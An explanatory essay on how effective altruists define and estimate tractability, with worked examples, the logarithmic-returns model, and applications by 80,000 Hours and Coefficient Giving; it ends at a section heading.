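Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Effective altruists have to guess it for every problem they compare. The comparison between bednets and preventing catastrophes, for example, depended mainly on a guess that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. When effective altruists first used the word "tractability", it meant little more than a fair chance of making progress.

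### From a judgement to a formula

The EA Forum's *ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness) traces the tractability criterion to Karnofsky's work around 2013. GiveWell had until then judged charities one at a time, and it was starting to look for whole causes that Good Ventures could fund for years. GiveWell (2013) planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what people could do about it and who else was working on it. It wanted causes that philanthropists neglected relative to their importance and tractability, but it didn't define either term.

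A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky applied the idea to American politics. He used tractability to mean the prospects of winning a policy change, soon or eventually. He thought he could reliably distinguish only three grades, which were issues where a window of opportunity was opening, crowded issues stuck in a stalemate, and everything else. He was reluctant to call any issue hopeless because it is hard to predict when a policy area will open up.

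Karnofsky also noticed that his criteria overlapped. If nobody is campaigning for a reform, it scores well for being uncrowded. The same fact also raises its tractability score, because a newcomer is more likely to change things where the existing campaign has gaps.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, removed the overlap by defining each criterion as a fraction. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt wrote the good done by an extra dollar as a product:

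good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The first fraction is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The share solved and the proportional increase in spending each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. If people have already spent R dollars, one more is a proportional increase of 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R. Cotton-Barratt admitted that the step is mathematically trivial, but thought it was worth taking because the three fractions are easier to estimate than the whole.

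Suppose a disease destroys 2 million years of healthy life each year, the world spends $100 million a year fighting it, and doubling that budget would prevent a tenth of the damage.

- Importance: each percentage point of the problem is worth 20,000 healthy years.
- Tractability: each 1 per cent increase in spending solves about 0.1 of a percentage point.
- Neglectedness: $1 million is a 1 per cent increase.

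An extra $1 million therefore buys about 20,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 2,000 healthy years, at $500 each.

Because the fractions multiply, a problem that scores very badly on one is usually a bad choice, however well it scores on the others. For example, Cotton-Barratt wouldn't spend an hour helping a bee, although it would be easy and nobody else is doing it.

80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and at first scored it by qualitative judgement. It changed the definition in 2017, and the essay *Against neglectedness* criticised the new version soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it. A 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem therefore counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. This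 lets the group compare a possible malaria vaccine with bednets, but it assumes risk neutrality.

"Direct effort" means work done to solve the problem. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Suppose ageing research receives $10 million a year directly, and other research contributes as much as another $990 million in direct spending would. Someone who counts only the $10 million will think the field 100 times more neglected than someone who counts $1 billion. But a 1 per cent increase in direct spending raises the total by only 0.01 per cent, so by her measure the field is also 100 times less tractable. The two differences cancel, provided she uses the same count for both factors.

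### Logarithmic returns

The three fractions are true by definition, so by themselves they can't tell a donor what will happen as a field grows. For that she needs to know how progress depends on spending. Effective altruists usually assume logarithmic returns, as in the earlier estimate of what an ordinary gift is worth. The share of the problem solved is then

share solved = c + k ln R,

for some constants c and k. The next dollar raises ln R by 1/R, so it solves k/R of the problem. If solving the whole problem would do an amount of good S, the next dollar does

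S × k × 1/R.

The three factors are again importance, tractability and neglectedness, but tractability is now the constant k, which doesn't depend on how much people have already spent. Doubling the resources from R to 2R solves a fraction k ln 2 of the problem, or about 0.69k, so if each doubling solves a tenth of the problem, k is about 0.14.

In the disease example, the first extra dollars buy healthy years at about $350 each (2 million × 0.144 ÷ $100 million is 0.0029 of a year per dollar). By the time the budget has doubled, each additional healthy year costs about $690. The earlier figure of $500 is the average over the doubling. The first figure is the relevant one for a small donor, and the average is the relevant one for a foundation that plans to double the field's budget.

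In a set of essays from 2014, Cotton-Barratt gave reasons to expect logarithmic returns, one of which concerns fields that contain many separate problems. Suppose a field has 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten would cost about $1 million each to solve, ten would cost $10 million each and ten would cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each group of ten costs ten times as much as the one before, as expected with logarithmic returns. Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, but Cotton-Barratt found that the pattern roughly held even if they worked on all the problems at once.

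Historical evidence gives some support to the idea that returns are logarithmic. If they are, progress should be steady when resources grow by a fixed percentage each year. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that major scientific discoveries had arrived at a constant rate while resources grew exponentially. The United States has also approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate despite exponential growth in spending. But drug development may have slowed for other reasons, and another gradually flattening curve could fit the same history.

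Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field's development. He cited a study that counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found that a logarithm fit mature fields but a square root fit young ones. Doubling a field's resources lowers the value of the next dollar by about 30 per cent under a square root and 50 per cent under a logarithm. A donor who assumes a logarithm will therefore overestimate how quickly returns diminish in a young field.

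### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some problems aren't made of many smaller ones. A commercial fusion reactor either works or it doesn't, and nobody knows within a factor of ten what it would cost to develop one. Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having a difficulty D and staying unsolved until total spending reaches D. D is unknown, so he treats every doubling of spending within some wide range as equally likely to be the one that solves the problem.

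Let z be total spending so far, and let p be the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. The model spreads p evenly over the distance from ln z to ln y, which is ln(y/z). One more dollar covers 1/z of that distance, so its chance of solving the problem is

p ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

This has the same form as k/R, with

k = p ÷ ln(y/z).

Suppose researchers have spent $100 million on a problem and think there is an even chance of solving it by the time total spending reaches $10 billion. That is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The formula gives k = 0.5 ÷ 4.6 = 0.11, and 0.69 × 0.11 is also about 7.5 per cent. Another $1 million has roughly a one-in-900 chance of solving the problem.

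The expected returns are logarithmic, although work on the problem will produce no benefit until someone solves it. The smooth curve is based on what people know about the problem in advance, so it can change as soon as they learn more.

An extra dollar for fusion research, however, mainly brings the discovery forward. It rarely decides whether the world ever gets fusion, because other funders will keep paying. Cotton-Barratt calculated the value of getting the discovery sooner, assuming that it would bring a benefit B each year, that others now spend R a year, and that their spending grows at a constant rate f.

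1. Total spending so far is about R/f, and it also grows at the rate f. Each year until spending reaches y therefore has the same chance of success, which is about f × p ÷ ln(y/z).
2. If the discovery would come in a year when others spend R′, an extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R′ of a year, which is worth B/R′.
3. R′ grows at the rate f, so adding up B/R′ over all future years gives about B ÷ (f × R).
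4. Multiplying the results of the first and third steps cancels f, which leaves B × p ÷ (R × ln(y/z)).

For fusion he used an annual budget of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The benefit per dollar is then

1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 4.6) ≈ $22.

He meant these as rough inputs, and concluded only that the world may be spending too little on fusion and that someone should do the calculation properly. At 3 per cent growth, total spending would take about 156 years to rise a hundredfold, so much of the benefit could arrive long after the donor's death. The formula assumes that the annual benefit grows fast enough to offset the usual discount on future money. If the benefit stayed at $1,000 billion and the discount rate were also 3 per cent, the answer would halve to about $11, which would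 still be a good investment.

The answer depends little on how much more work the problem needs, which is the hardest thing to guess. In the table, only that guess changes, and the chance of success stays at 50%.

| Total spending needed for an even chance, compared with today's | k | Chance of success per doubling | Benefit per dollar for fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.22 | 15% | $43 |
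| 100 times | 0.11 | 7.5% | $22 |
| 1,000 times | 0.07 | 5% | $14 |
| 10,000 times | 0.05 | 3.8% | $11 |

A 1,000-fold error in estimating the work required changes tractability only fourfold, because the formula uses the logarithm of y/z. Cotton-Barratt inferred that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors when people compare problems. He found this reassuring because tractability also involves the most guesswork.

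This is true only while the chance of success, p, stays within a modest range. If p is one in a million instead of one in two, tractability falls by a factor of 500,000. For problems where spending hasn't yet reached the range in which success is plausible, Cotton-Barratt also multiplied k by a correction, θ, which can be close to zero. So a donor can worry less about how much work a problem needs than about whether it has a solution or whether anyone could reach it soon.

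### Are most problems about equally tractable?

In a 2022 EA Forum essay, Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline was a problem that one doubling of resources would have a 10 per cent chance of solving.

A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling of resources. Such problems are rare, at least among important ones that few people work on, because someone would usually have solved them already. A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would lose only 1 per cent with each doubling, so ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, would solve only a tenth of it. Kwa thought that most solvable problems are easier than this, since people with 1,000 times the resources could do a great deal. That leaves most problems in a range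 from 1 to 100 per cent solved per doubling.

Scale and neglectedness vary far more than tractability. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, a difference of more than 3,000 times. If one problem is 300 times as large as another and equally neglected, someone who says the smaller one is 100 times more tractable needs to justify that claim. On Kwa's argument, they would have to show that the two problems lie at opposite ends of the tractability range, or that one of them is an exception to logarithmic returns.

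One of Kwa's examples of a very difficult problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He thought people could have a much better than 10 per cent chance of solving it with 1,000 times the resources. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step.

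The proof fits Kwa's view that even extremely hard problems may be within reach, but it does little to show where they fall in his range. His argument is about how much progress additional resources would bring, whereas here AI changed what a given amount of money could buy. In 2022, an economist estimating the cost of another thousandfold increase in mathematical research would have been thinking mostly about mathematicians' salaries.

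The argument for Kwa's lower limit is weaker for problems that already receive a lot of money. A thousandfold increase in global health spending would cost $300 trillion a year, more than twice what the world produces, and nobody has useful intuitions about what that would achieve. A donor has to estimate the effect of the next few per cent of spending instead, which could easily be less than if returns were logarithmic and each doubling solved 1 per cent of the problem.

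Readers of the essay raised several other objections, including one about past failure. A student who has worked on a maths problem for 100 hours and tried every method she knows may well have less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100. Kwa at first replied that she might still find a trick, and that only very strong evidence could justify a figure much below 1 per cent. He later said that he kept changing his mind. He thought the answer depended on whether she could learn new methods, and that a whole academic field was more like a student who could. This seems right about fields that are still attracting new people and ideas, but less convincing about a campaign that has used the same tactics for 30 years.

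Another objection was that tractability depends on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. Fewer than 10 per cent of the world's people are undernourished. Suppose that doubling the money spent on hunger would feed a fifth of them. Someone who defines the problem as the remaining hunger would say the doubling solves 20 per cent of it, while someone who defines it as feeding everybody, including those who already eat enough, would say at most 2 per cent. The second problem is at least ten times as large, so the product of scale and tractability is the same, but the two people would disagree about whether hunger is tractable.

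Some of the similarity Kwa found may therefore come from how people choose and describe problems. They tend to describe a problem so that most of it remains unsolved but a serious effort could make noticeable progress, and problems described this way will have similar tractability. The objection doesn't undermine his advice to be suspicious of large claimed differences, but it does mean that a tractability figure is of little use without a definition of the problem.

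Kwa's range also assumes that extra work moves a problem towards its solution, but more effort may not help at all. Changes that affect wild animals, for example, may make their lives better or worse on the whole, and researchers know little about which. If half of the plausible projects would do harm, doubling resources could have an expected effect close to zero, even if every project were carried out as planned. Research into what would help might still be tractable, which is a reason to redefine the problem before giving up on it.

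### When returns aren't logarithmic

Some problems shrink by the same amount with every dollar. Suppose 100 million poor families each need a single payment of $1,000, so solving the whole problem would cost $100 billion. If donors have spent $1 billion, doubling the total solves another 1 per cent of the problem. If they have spent $10 billion, doubling it solves another 10 per cent. Measured by the share that doubling solves, the problem looks ten times more tractable in the second case. It is also a tenth as neglected, and $1,000 helps one family in both cases, so a donor would be mistaken to prefer the first case because it was more neglected.

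For problems like this, Kwa recommended combining tractability and neglectedness into a single figure, the share of the problem that each extra dollar solves. MacAskill and two colleagues made a similar change in 2022, replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how the work already done affects the value of more work. According to the *ITN framework*, leverage also covers problems where each extra dollar does more good as total spending rises. With bednets, each extra dollar does about the same good while many similar villages remain unprotected, though the last villages are usually harder to reach.

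Returns can also increase when a problem has a known minimum cost. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no direct chance of solving the problem, because delivering doses to billions of people was certain to cost far more. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a very good chance. Under logarithmic returns, these two doublings would be equally valuable. The early million could still have been worth spending if it had persuaded governments to pay sooner, but its value would have come from the money it attracted.

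A known maximum cost has the opposite effect. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work for $100 million, the chance of success jumps as spending approaches that figure, however uncertain people are about finding a quicker way. A donor who knows either limit should use it, because the logarithm is meant for people who know almost nothing about the cost.

Many building projects produce nothing until they are finished, and engineers can estimate their costs quite closely. Suppose funders have promised $80 million for a railway, and a donor is considering adding $10 million. If the railway will certainly cost $85 million, her gift allows it to be finished, but if it will certainly cost $120 million, her gift achieves nothing unless someone else provides the remaining $30 million.

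Now suppose the $80 million is for a research problem that might cost anything from $10 million to $1 billion, with every doubling equally likely. The chance that the cost lies between $80 million and $90 million, where her $10 million gift would be decisive, is ln(90/80) ÷ ln(100), or 2.6 per cent. If she took a single best guess of $85 million and credited herself with the whole solution, she would overestimate her effect almost fortyfold. But the gift may still be a good one, because if solving the problem is worth $1 billion, a 2.6 per cent chance of making the difference is worth $26 million.

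Other problems are intractable because they may have no solution. Cotton-Barratt's example is a perpetual motion machine, which rates very highly on importance and neglectedness because it would be enormously valuable and almost nobody is trying to build one. Only the tiny chance that it is possible rules it out. A donor who multiplies that tiny chance by a large enough benefit could still conclude that the project is worth funding, which is the same problem that Pascal's mugger raises.

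A problem may also have a solution that nobody yet knows how to look for. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the rewards, because they had no way to attack them. If teleportation is possible, the first step is probably a discovery in some other part of physics, and someone who wanted to work towards it would have little idea which part to study. Physicists know of no law against sending people to other stars, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it is certain not to happen soon. In such cases the next doubling achieves almost nothing, although the tenth might achieve a lot.

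This makes extreme neglect hard to interpret. A reader of Kwa's essay looked for organisations that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund, so a donor could not take advantage of the problem's neglect. He suggested that problems with almost no resources often lack them for a reason, such as a law that stops foreigners from funding work on air pollution in China. The study that found square-root returns in young fields points the other way, since it implies that money goes further there than logarithmic returns would suggest. But it covers only fields that succeeded well enough for someone to count their leading researchers, so it leaves out those that never got started.

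GiveWell was more hopeful in 2013. It said that a cause with no projects ready for funding may still have room for more money, because funders often have to commit to a cause before anyone proposes good projects. This reasoning applies to heat adaptation if what it lacks is a salaried founder, but not to teleportation, where a funder could commit for decades without receiving a proposal worth funding.

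## How is the tractability criterion applied to a real problem?

People can make their estimates of tractability less arbitrary by working through seven steps, the first four of which follow advice from 80,000 Hours.

1. Define the problem in writing, including which diseases, countries or groups of people it covers.
2. Count the money and full-time staff already devoted to it. 80,000 Hours assumes that somebody spends at least $1 million a year on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.
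3. Describe what a doubling of that effort would pay for, and estimate how much of the remaining problem it would solve.
4. Check the estimate against evidence.
5. Replace the single estimate with a range.
6. Multiply the size of the problem by the share solved, then divide the cost of the doubling by the result to get a cost per unit of good.
7. Do the same for the other problem, and see whether the ranking changes anywhere within the ranges.

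Finding evidence takes the most work. The best evidence is a trial of the programme that the new money would expand, or a record of what past spending achieved. Without either, 80,000 Hours looks for promising ideas that are cheap to test, a good track record in a related field, or a long shot that would solve much of the problem if it worked. For problems that need an invention, it relies on judgement, ideally with a survey of experts. It also starts from a sceptical prior.

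The evaluator should also be able to name a plan for tackling the problem. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa argued that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, but he made an exception for problems with no feasible plan, so she can't rely on that range if she has no plan.

### Two problems compared

Suppose Problem A is an eye infection and Problem B is a common heart disease, with these invented figures.

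| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life-years lost each year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Spending each year | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Share that a doubling would solve | 5% | 10% |
| Life-years that a doubling would buy | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Cost per life-year | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Problem B is ten times as large as problem A and twice as tractable, but money spent on A does five times as much good because B already receives 100 times as much funding. B would be the better choice only if doubling A's funding solved less than 1 per cent of A. At exactly 1 per cent, the extra $100 million would buy 10,000 life-years at $10,000 each, the same cost per life-year as for B.

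The evaluator isn't sure of either percentage. If doubling the funding could solve anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent of A, a life-year there costs between $1,000 and $5,000. If the range for B is 5 to 25 per cent, a life-year costs between $4,000 and $20,000. B is the better choice only if A is near the bottom of its range and B near the top, so she should choose A.

80,000 Hours would be less confident that Problem A is the better choice. It scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much good, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Problem A gets 8 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and about 5.4 for solvability, or 19.4 in all. Problem B gets 10, 2 and 6, or 18. The gap of 1.4 points is a fivefold difference. The group treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points,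 a hundredfold difference. That much caution makes sense when the tractability figures are guesses, but it would be excessive if good trials supported both.

### Moving the boundary

Suppose the evaluator expands Problem A to include people whom the infection has already blinded and no treatment can help. They lose another 4 million healthy years each year, so the problem is now five times as large. Doubling the current $100 million of spending would still buy 50,000 life-years, at the same cost of $2,000 each, but that is now only 1 per cent of the problem.

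She could also narrow the problem to half of the affected countries, with half the burden and half the spending. If the countries are alike, doubling the spending there costs $50 million and buys 25,000 life-years, again at $2,000 each.

The answer changes if she picks a part that differs from the rest. Suppose B includes a childhood heart disease that causes the loss of 500,000 life-years and receives $20 million a year, and doubling that funding would solve 5 per cent of the problem. The extra $20 million would save 25,000 life-years at $800 each, which beats A. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health. Money does go further on the narrow problem, but comparing the best part of B with the whole of A shows only that she searched B more carefully.

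### Common mistakes

The arithmetic goes wrong when people define the problem differently for different factors. If the evaluator adds people who are already blind to the importance figure but keeps her estimate that a doubling solves 5 per cent, she will conclude that $100 million buys 250,000 life-years at $400 each. The problem looks five times as promising because she has added people whom nobody can help. This mistake is easy to make with broad and vaguely defined problems, because people can include a huge goal in the importance figure without asking whether anyone can affect it.

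People also count all the harm a problem causes but only some of the work being done on it. Suppose governments and carmakers spend $20 billion a year on road safety, charities spend $20 million, and doubling the whole budget would prevent a tenth of road deaths. Another $20 million would raise total spending by 0.1 per cent and, with logarithmic returns, prevent about 0.014 per cent of the deaths. Someone who looks only at the charities' spending might conclude that it would prevent a tenth of them, overestimating the value of a donation by a factor of about 700.

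Another mistake is to count neglectedness twice. Suppose doubling the funding for either of two equally large diseases would solve 5 per cent of the problem, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million. An extra $1 million would do about ten times as much good for the first. If a scorer therefore rates the first disease ten times more tractable, and then multiplies by ten again because it is more neglected, she will think it 100 times better. She can avoid this by basing tractability on what doubling the funding would achieve, not on what an extra $1 million would.

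Some people mistakenly give a problem a very low tractability score because they don't know whether an approach will work. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a problem is equally likely to solve 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of it. The expected share solved is 3.7 per cent, well above the middle figure, because the best case contributes most of it. Repeated failure by well-funded teams is evidence that a problem is intractable, but a lack of attempts is only weak evidence. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of inventing a hopeful best case, so they should be able to explain what would have to happen for a doubling to solve a tenth of the problem.

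It is a mistake to rate a problem by its best-known solution. Vaccinating children is one of the most effective ways to improve health, but 80,000 Hours points out that governments and large foundations already pay for most of what is possible, so extra money may have to go to something else. The best-known solution may also reach only part of the problem. If a vaccine can prevent a fifth of the cases of a disease, no amount of spending on it will prevent more than that. A problem whose only famous solution has failed may still have cheaper ones that few people have tried.

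### Choosing American policy causes

Coefficient Giving, then still part of GiveWell, used the three criteria in 2014 to decide which areas of American policy to fund. Karnofsky looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and were competitive on the other two, rather than multiplying the three. His *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* groups the candidates by the criterion on which they stood out.

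| Stood out for | Leading candidates | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Criminal justice reform | Crime was falling, state budgets were tight, and some conservatives now wanted fewer people in prison |
| Importance | Migration for work, macroeconomic policy | Moving to a richer country can multiply a person's income several times, and a few economic decisions can affect a whole country's growth and employment |
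| Neglectedness | Zoning reform, incentives for organ donation | Hardly anyone was campaigning for them |

He passed over same-sex marriage because campaigners told him they were already close to winning, so another large funder would probably change little. He left education aside because the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations already had a lot of influence on policy.

Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, gave the highest priority to hiring someone for criminal justice, factory farming or macroeconomic policy. Migration and zoning came second because he had found too few people and organisations to fund. Zoning had been attractive because it was extremely neglected, but that neglect also made it hard to spend money there.

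Coefficient Giving judged the tractability of zoning reform without putting a percentage on it. Many American cities forbid dense new housing, which raises rents and keeps people away from well-paid jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Land Use Reform* cites estimates that such rules raised prices by 53 per cent in San Francisco and 34 per cent in Los Angeles. It put the economic loss very roughly at $100 billion, based on the total value of homes in five expensive areas.

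The group suspected that reform was unusually tractable for a problem of this importance. Opponents were strong in their own neighbourhoods but not organised more widely, reform had supporters on the left and the right, and builders and construction workers stood to gain from it. Most of the harm also came from a few cities, so campaigners wouldn't have to win everywhere. However, homeowners had a financial reason to keep housing scarce, and they vote in local elections. Nobody estimated what share of the problem doubling the campaign would solve, and the estimate would have been of little use because there was almost no campaign to double.

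By March 2025, ten years later, the group had given almost $27 million to housing reform, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). One early grant let Brian Hanlon, a volunteer with a job at the US Forest Service, campaign full-time. He later founded California YIMBY ("yes in my backyard"), whose successes include SB 79, a 2025 state law that allows blocks of flats near frequent public transport. In New York, another grantee helped to pass City of Yes, which the city's planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years.

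We can use these figures to compare the grants with bednets. Suppose each additional home is worth $50,000 more to society than it costs, an invented figure. The 80,000 New York homes are then worth $4 billion, and the grants paid for themselves if they deserve even 0.7 per cent of the credit. But 80,000 Hours' *Land use reform* notes that the gains go mostly to middle-class people in a rich country. In the earlier estimate of the harm done by finance workers, a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation did as much good as $80 given to Americans. To do as much good as bednets, the grants would have to deserve 54 per cent of the credit for the New York homes. If SB 79 adds another 300,000 homes, they would have to deserve about 11 per cent of the credit for both reforms.

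That share is plausible for the movement's earliest major funder, but rising rents would have put pressure on politicians anyway. Most of the homes don't exist yet, and the group itself says most of the work is still to come.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organization now gives more weight to importance and neglectedness than to tractability. Political opportunities can open and close without warning, and he had seen surprising progress on causes that at first looked intractable. His example is Strep A, a bacterial disease that kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but receives about a hundredth as much money for vaccine research. If the two diseases are about equally important, someone who preferred to fund HIV vaccine research would have to believe it was about 100 times more tractable.

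Berger's experience supports the view that people often underestimate tractability, but a funder mostly learns about the causes it supports. It wouldn't have found out if the causes it turned down really were hopeless. Housing isn't a good example of misjudged tractability either, because the original investigation had called it unusually tractable. Berger also says that biosecurity grants made before COVID-19 led to some accomplishments, but that governments have largely not made the needed reforms.

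### 80,000 Hours' scored list

80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores for each problem. In 2016 it scored risks from AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, which came last, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Tractability had little to do with some of the largest gaps. A reply in the EA Forum discussion *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* explained that the group gave AI and factory farming similar scores for neglectedness and solvability but considered AI 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, mainly because it might contribute to human extinction or have other very long-term effects.

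Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* quotes a solvability score of 4 for AI. On 80,000 Hours' scale, this means that doubling the effort would solve about 1 per cent of the problem. If the true figure were 10 per cent, AI would gain two points, but it could lose four to six if future generations were given no special weight. Readers who disagreed with 80,000 Hours about the far future could see from the scores that this disagreement was what mattered, and they could change the assumptions in a quiz on its website.

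80,000 Hours never took its total scores literally. Some scores suggested that one problem was 10,000 times more pressing than another, which the group didn't believe, partly because a very high score may be a sign of a mistake. It later stopped using numerical scores for its list because staff felt that the calculations didn't drive their views and made the ranking look more precise than it was. In the EA Forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, staff said that one person now gathers opinions from inside and outside the organisation, and that the group regularly surveys experts and advisers who share its values.

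80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* still uses the three factors, phrased as plain questions. The group continues to revise its ranking, and in June 2025 it added the danger that someone might use AI to seize power, placing it near the top (80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025)).

80,000 Hours still relies on counting people when it argues for ranking AI risks first. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems doing what people intend, and only tens on many other AI risks. On the old scale, a risk with ten people working on it would score four points higher for neglectedness than one with 1,000. The higher score is justified only if others aren't reducing the same risk under another name. Lawyers and election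 officials, for example, may do a good deal to prevent a seizure of power without mentioning AI.

Dropping the scores probably made the list reflect more accurately how the group reaches its conclusions. It also left readers less able to see which factor decides a ranking and to substitute their own judgement.

### Personal fit

Someone choosing a career also has to consider how good she would be at the work. 80,000 Hours adds personal fit to the three factors, with a score of 0 for a bad match, 2 for a reasonable one and 4 for someone who could become a world leader in the field. Every two points represent a tenfold difference, so an exceptional match counts 100 times as much as a bad one. The group bases this range on its view that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median.

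Suppose a doctor is a reasonable fit for work on the eye infection and an exceptional fit for work on the heart disease. Adding her fit scores gives 19.4 + 2 = 21.4 for Problem A and 18 + 4 = 22 for Problem B. She should therefore work on B, although a dollar does five times as much good on A. A donor should still choose A, because fit matters much less to someone who contributes only money. The doctor could also work on B and donate to A.

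The lowest score for a bad match is too generous, since 80,000 Hours itself says that a person who finds a field totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing. A bad match lowers a problem's total by at most four points, so a problem 1,000 times more promising than the alternative would still score higher. Someone who can't bring herself to do the work should rule the problem out, whatever its total.

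Fit is also easy to misjudge. 80,000 Hours suggests that people estimate how they would rank among others in the field, then consider how much performance varies there. It warns that people tend to stick with what they already do and underestimate how interested they could become in something new. A problem needs many kinds of worker, so a doctor who would make a poor laboratory scientist might do well running a clinic or advising a health ministry on the same disease.

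## Is it better to score problems or to estimate cost-effectiveness directly?

The evaluator who compared the eye infection with the heart disease wanted to know the cost of a healthy year for each, and she estimated it by guessing three other numbers. John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued on the EA Forum that evaluators should estimate that cost directly whenever they can.

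Halstead wrote that what matters is the good done by an extra dollar. Under 80,000 Hours' definitions, multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives exactly that, so anyone who knows all three already knows the cost-effectiveness and didn't need to split it into factors. If tractability instead means the share of a problem that an extra dollar solves, neglectedness is unnecessary, because importance times tractability gives the good done by that dollar.

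One of Halstead's examples comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who compared economic research with a programme that gives very poor households assets and training. The programme produced benefits worth about $1,720 for every $1,000 spent. Employing all the world's economists, perhaps 40,000 people at $150,000 each, costs $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic policy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. Halstead added that if the economists raised the chance of that change by only 4 percentage points, their work did more good than the household programme. On these figures, their work was worth $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent. Pritchett did not need to estimate the total benefits of economic growth or ask whether economics was neglected.

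But the 4 points are a guess. At 3 points the research returns $1,400 per $1,000, and the households' programme returns more. Halstead thought the economists had probably done much more than that, and he may be right, but the direct estimate still relies on guesswork, just in a different place from scoring.

Halstead would still use the framework, without a total score, when nobody can estimate cost-effectiveness directly. He would first compare problems by their size relative to current spending. Then he would judge whether other factors that affect progress, such as political opposition or the need for many parties to cooperate, differ enough to change the ranking. For example, nuclear power gets less attention than renewable energy but is also less popular.

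The philosopher Michael Plant pointed out a flaw in its first step. Suppose it costs the same to help any poor person, and someone calls helping one of them, P, a separate problem. If P currently gets no aid, that problem's ratio of size to spending is infinite, although helping P does no more good than helping P's neighbour. Halstead replied that this was an extreme case and that comparing, say, malaria with diabetes still makes sense. That seems right, but it means the step works only for problems defined in similar ways.

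### Problems or solutions?

*How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of Plant's doctoral thesis, goes further than Halstead. Donors can pay for bednets or cash transfers, but not for "global poverty" itself. An evaluator who says that doubling the money would solve 5 per cent of a problem must have some way of spending it in mind, and if she wants to do the most good, it should be the best way she knows. On this view, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best solutions found so far for poverty are more cost-effective than the best found for climate change.

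Plant accepted that people can sometimes reject a whole problem at once, when they know something that is true of all its solutions. The problem may be impossible to solve or too small for solving it to matter much, or other people may be about to solve it, as when someone is already pulling the child out of the pond. He compared this to planning a holiday. A traveller can rule out a country because it is too expensive, but in the end she has to visit a particular town. Plant would then make a rough estimate for the most promising solution to each remaining problem, and a careful one for the best of those.

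Rejecting a problem is risky because people then stop looking for solutions to it and may miss a good one. Plant thought this might partly explain why effective altruists had overlooked mental health. His own example of an unsolvable problem was American gun control, where he thought the opposition was too strong for any political effort to succeed. Coefficient Giving's experience with housing and other causes suggests that people should revisit such judgments periodically.

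Coefficient Giving's estimates show that the two methods differ little. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a team developing a cheap scanner to detect lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it, and then get lead out of the paint on sale. They concluded that a $350,000 grant would, on average, cut the world's lead burden by 0.16 per cent, or about 23,000 years of healthy life at $15 each.

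This calculation multiplies the size of the whole problem by the share solved, so it uses importance and a form of tractability. It leaves out how much everyone else spends on lead, but that spending matters when estimating what would have happened without the grant. If there was an even chance that another funder would have paid for the scanner, each healthy year really cost $30.

### Can a problem be too neglected?

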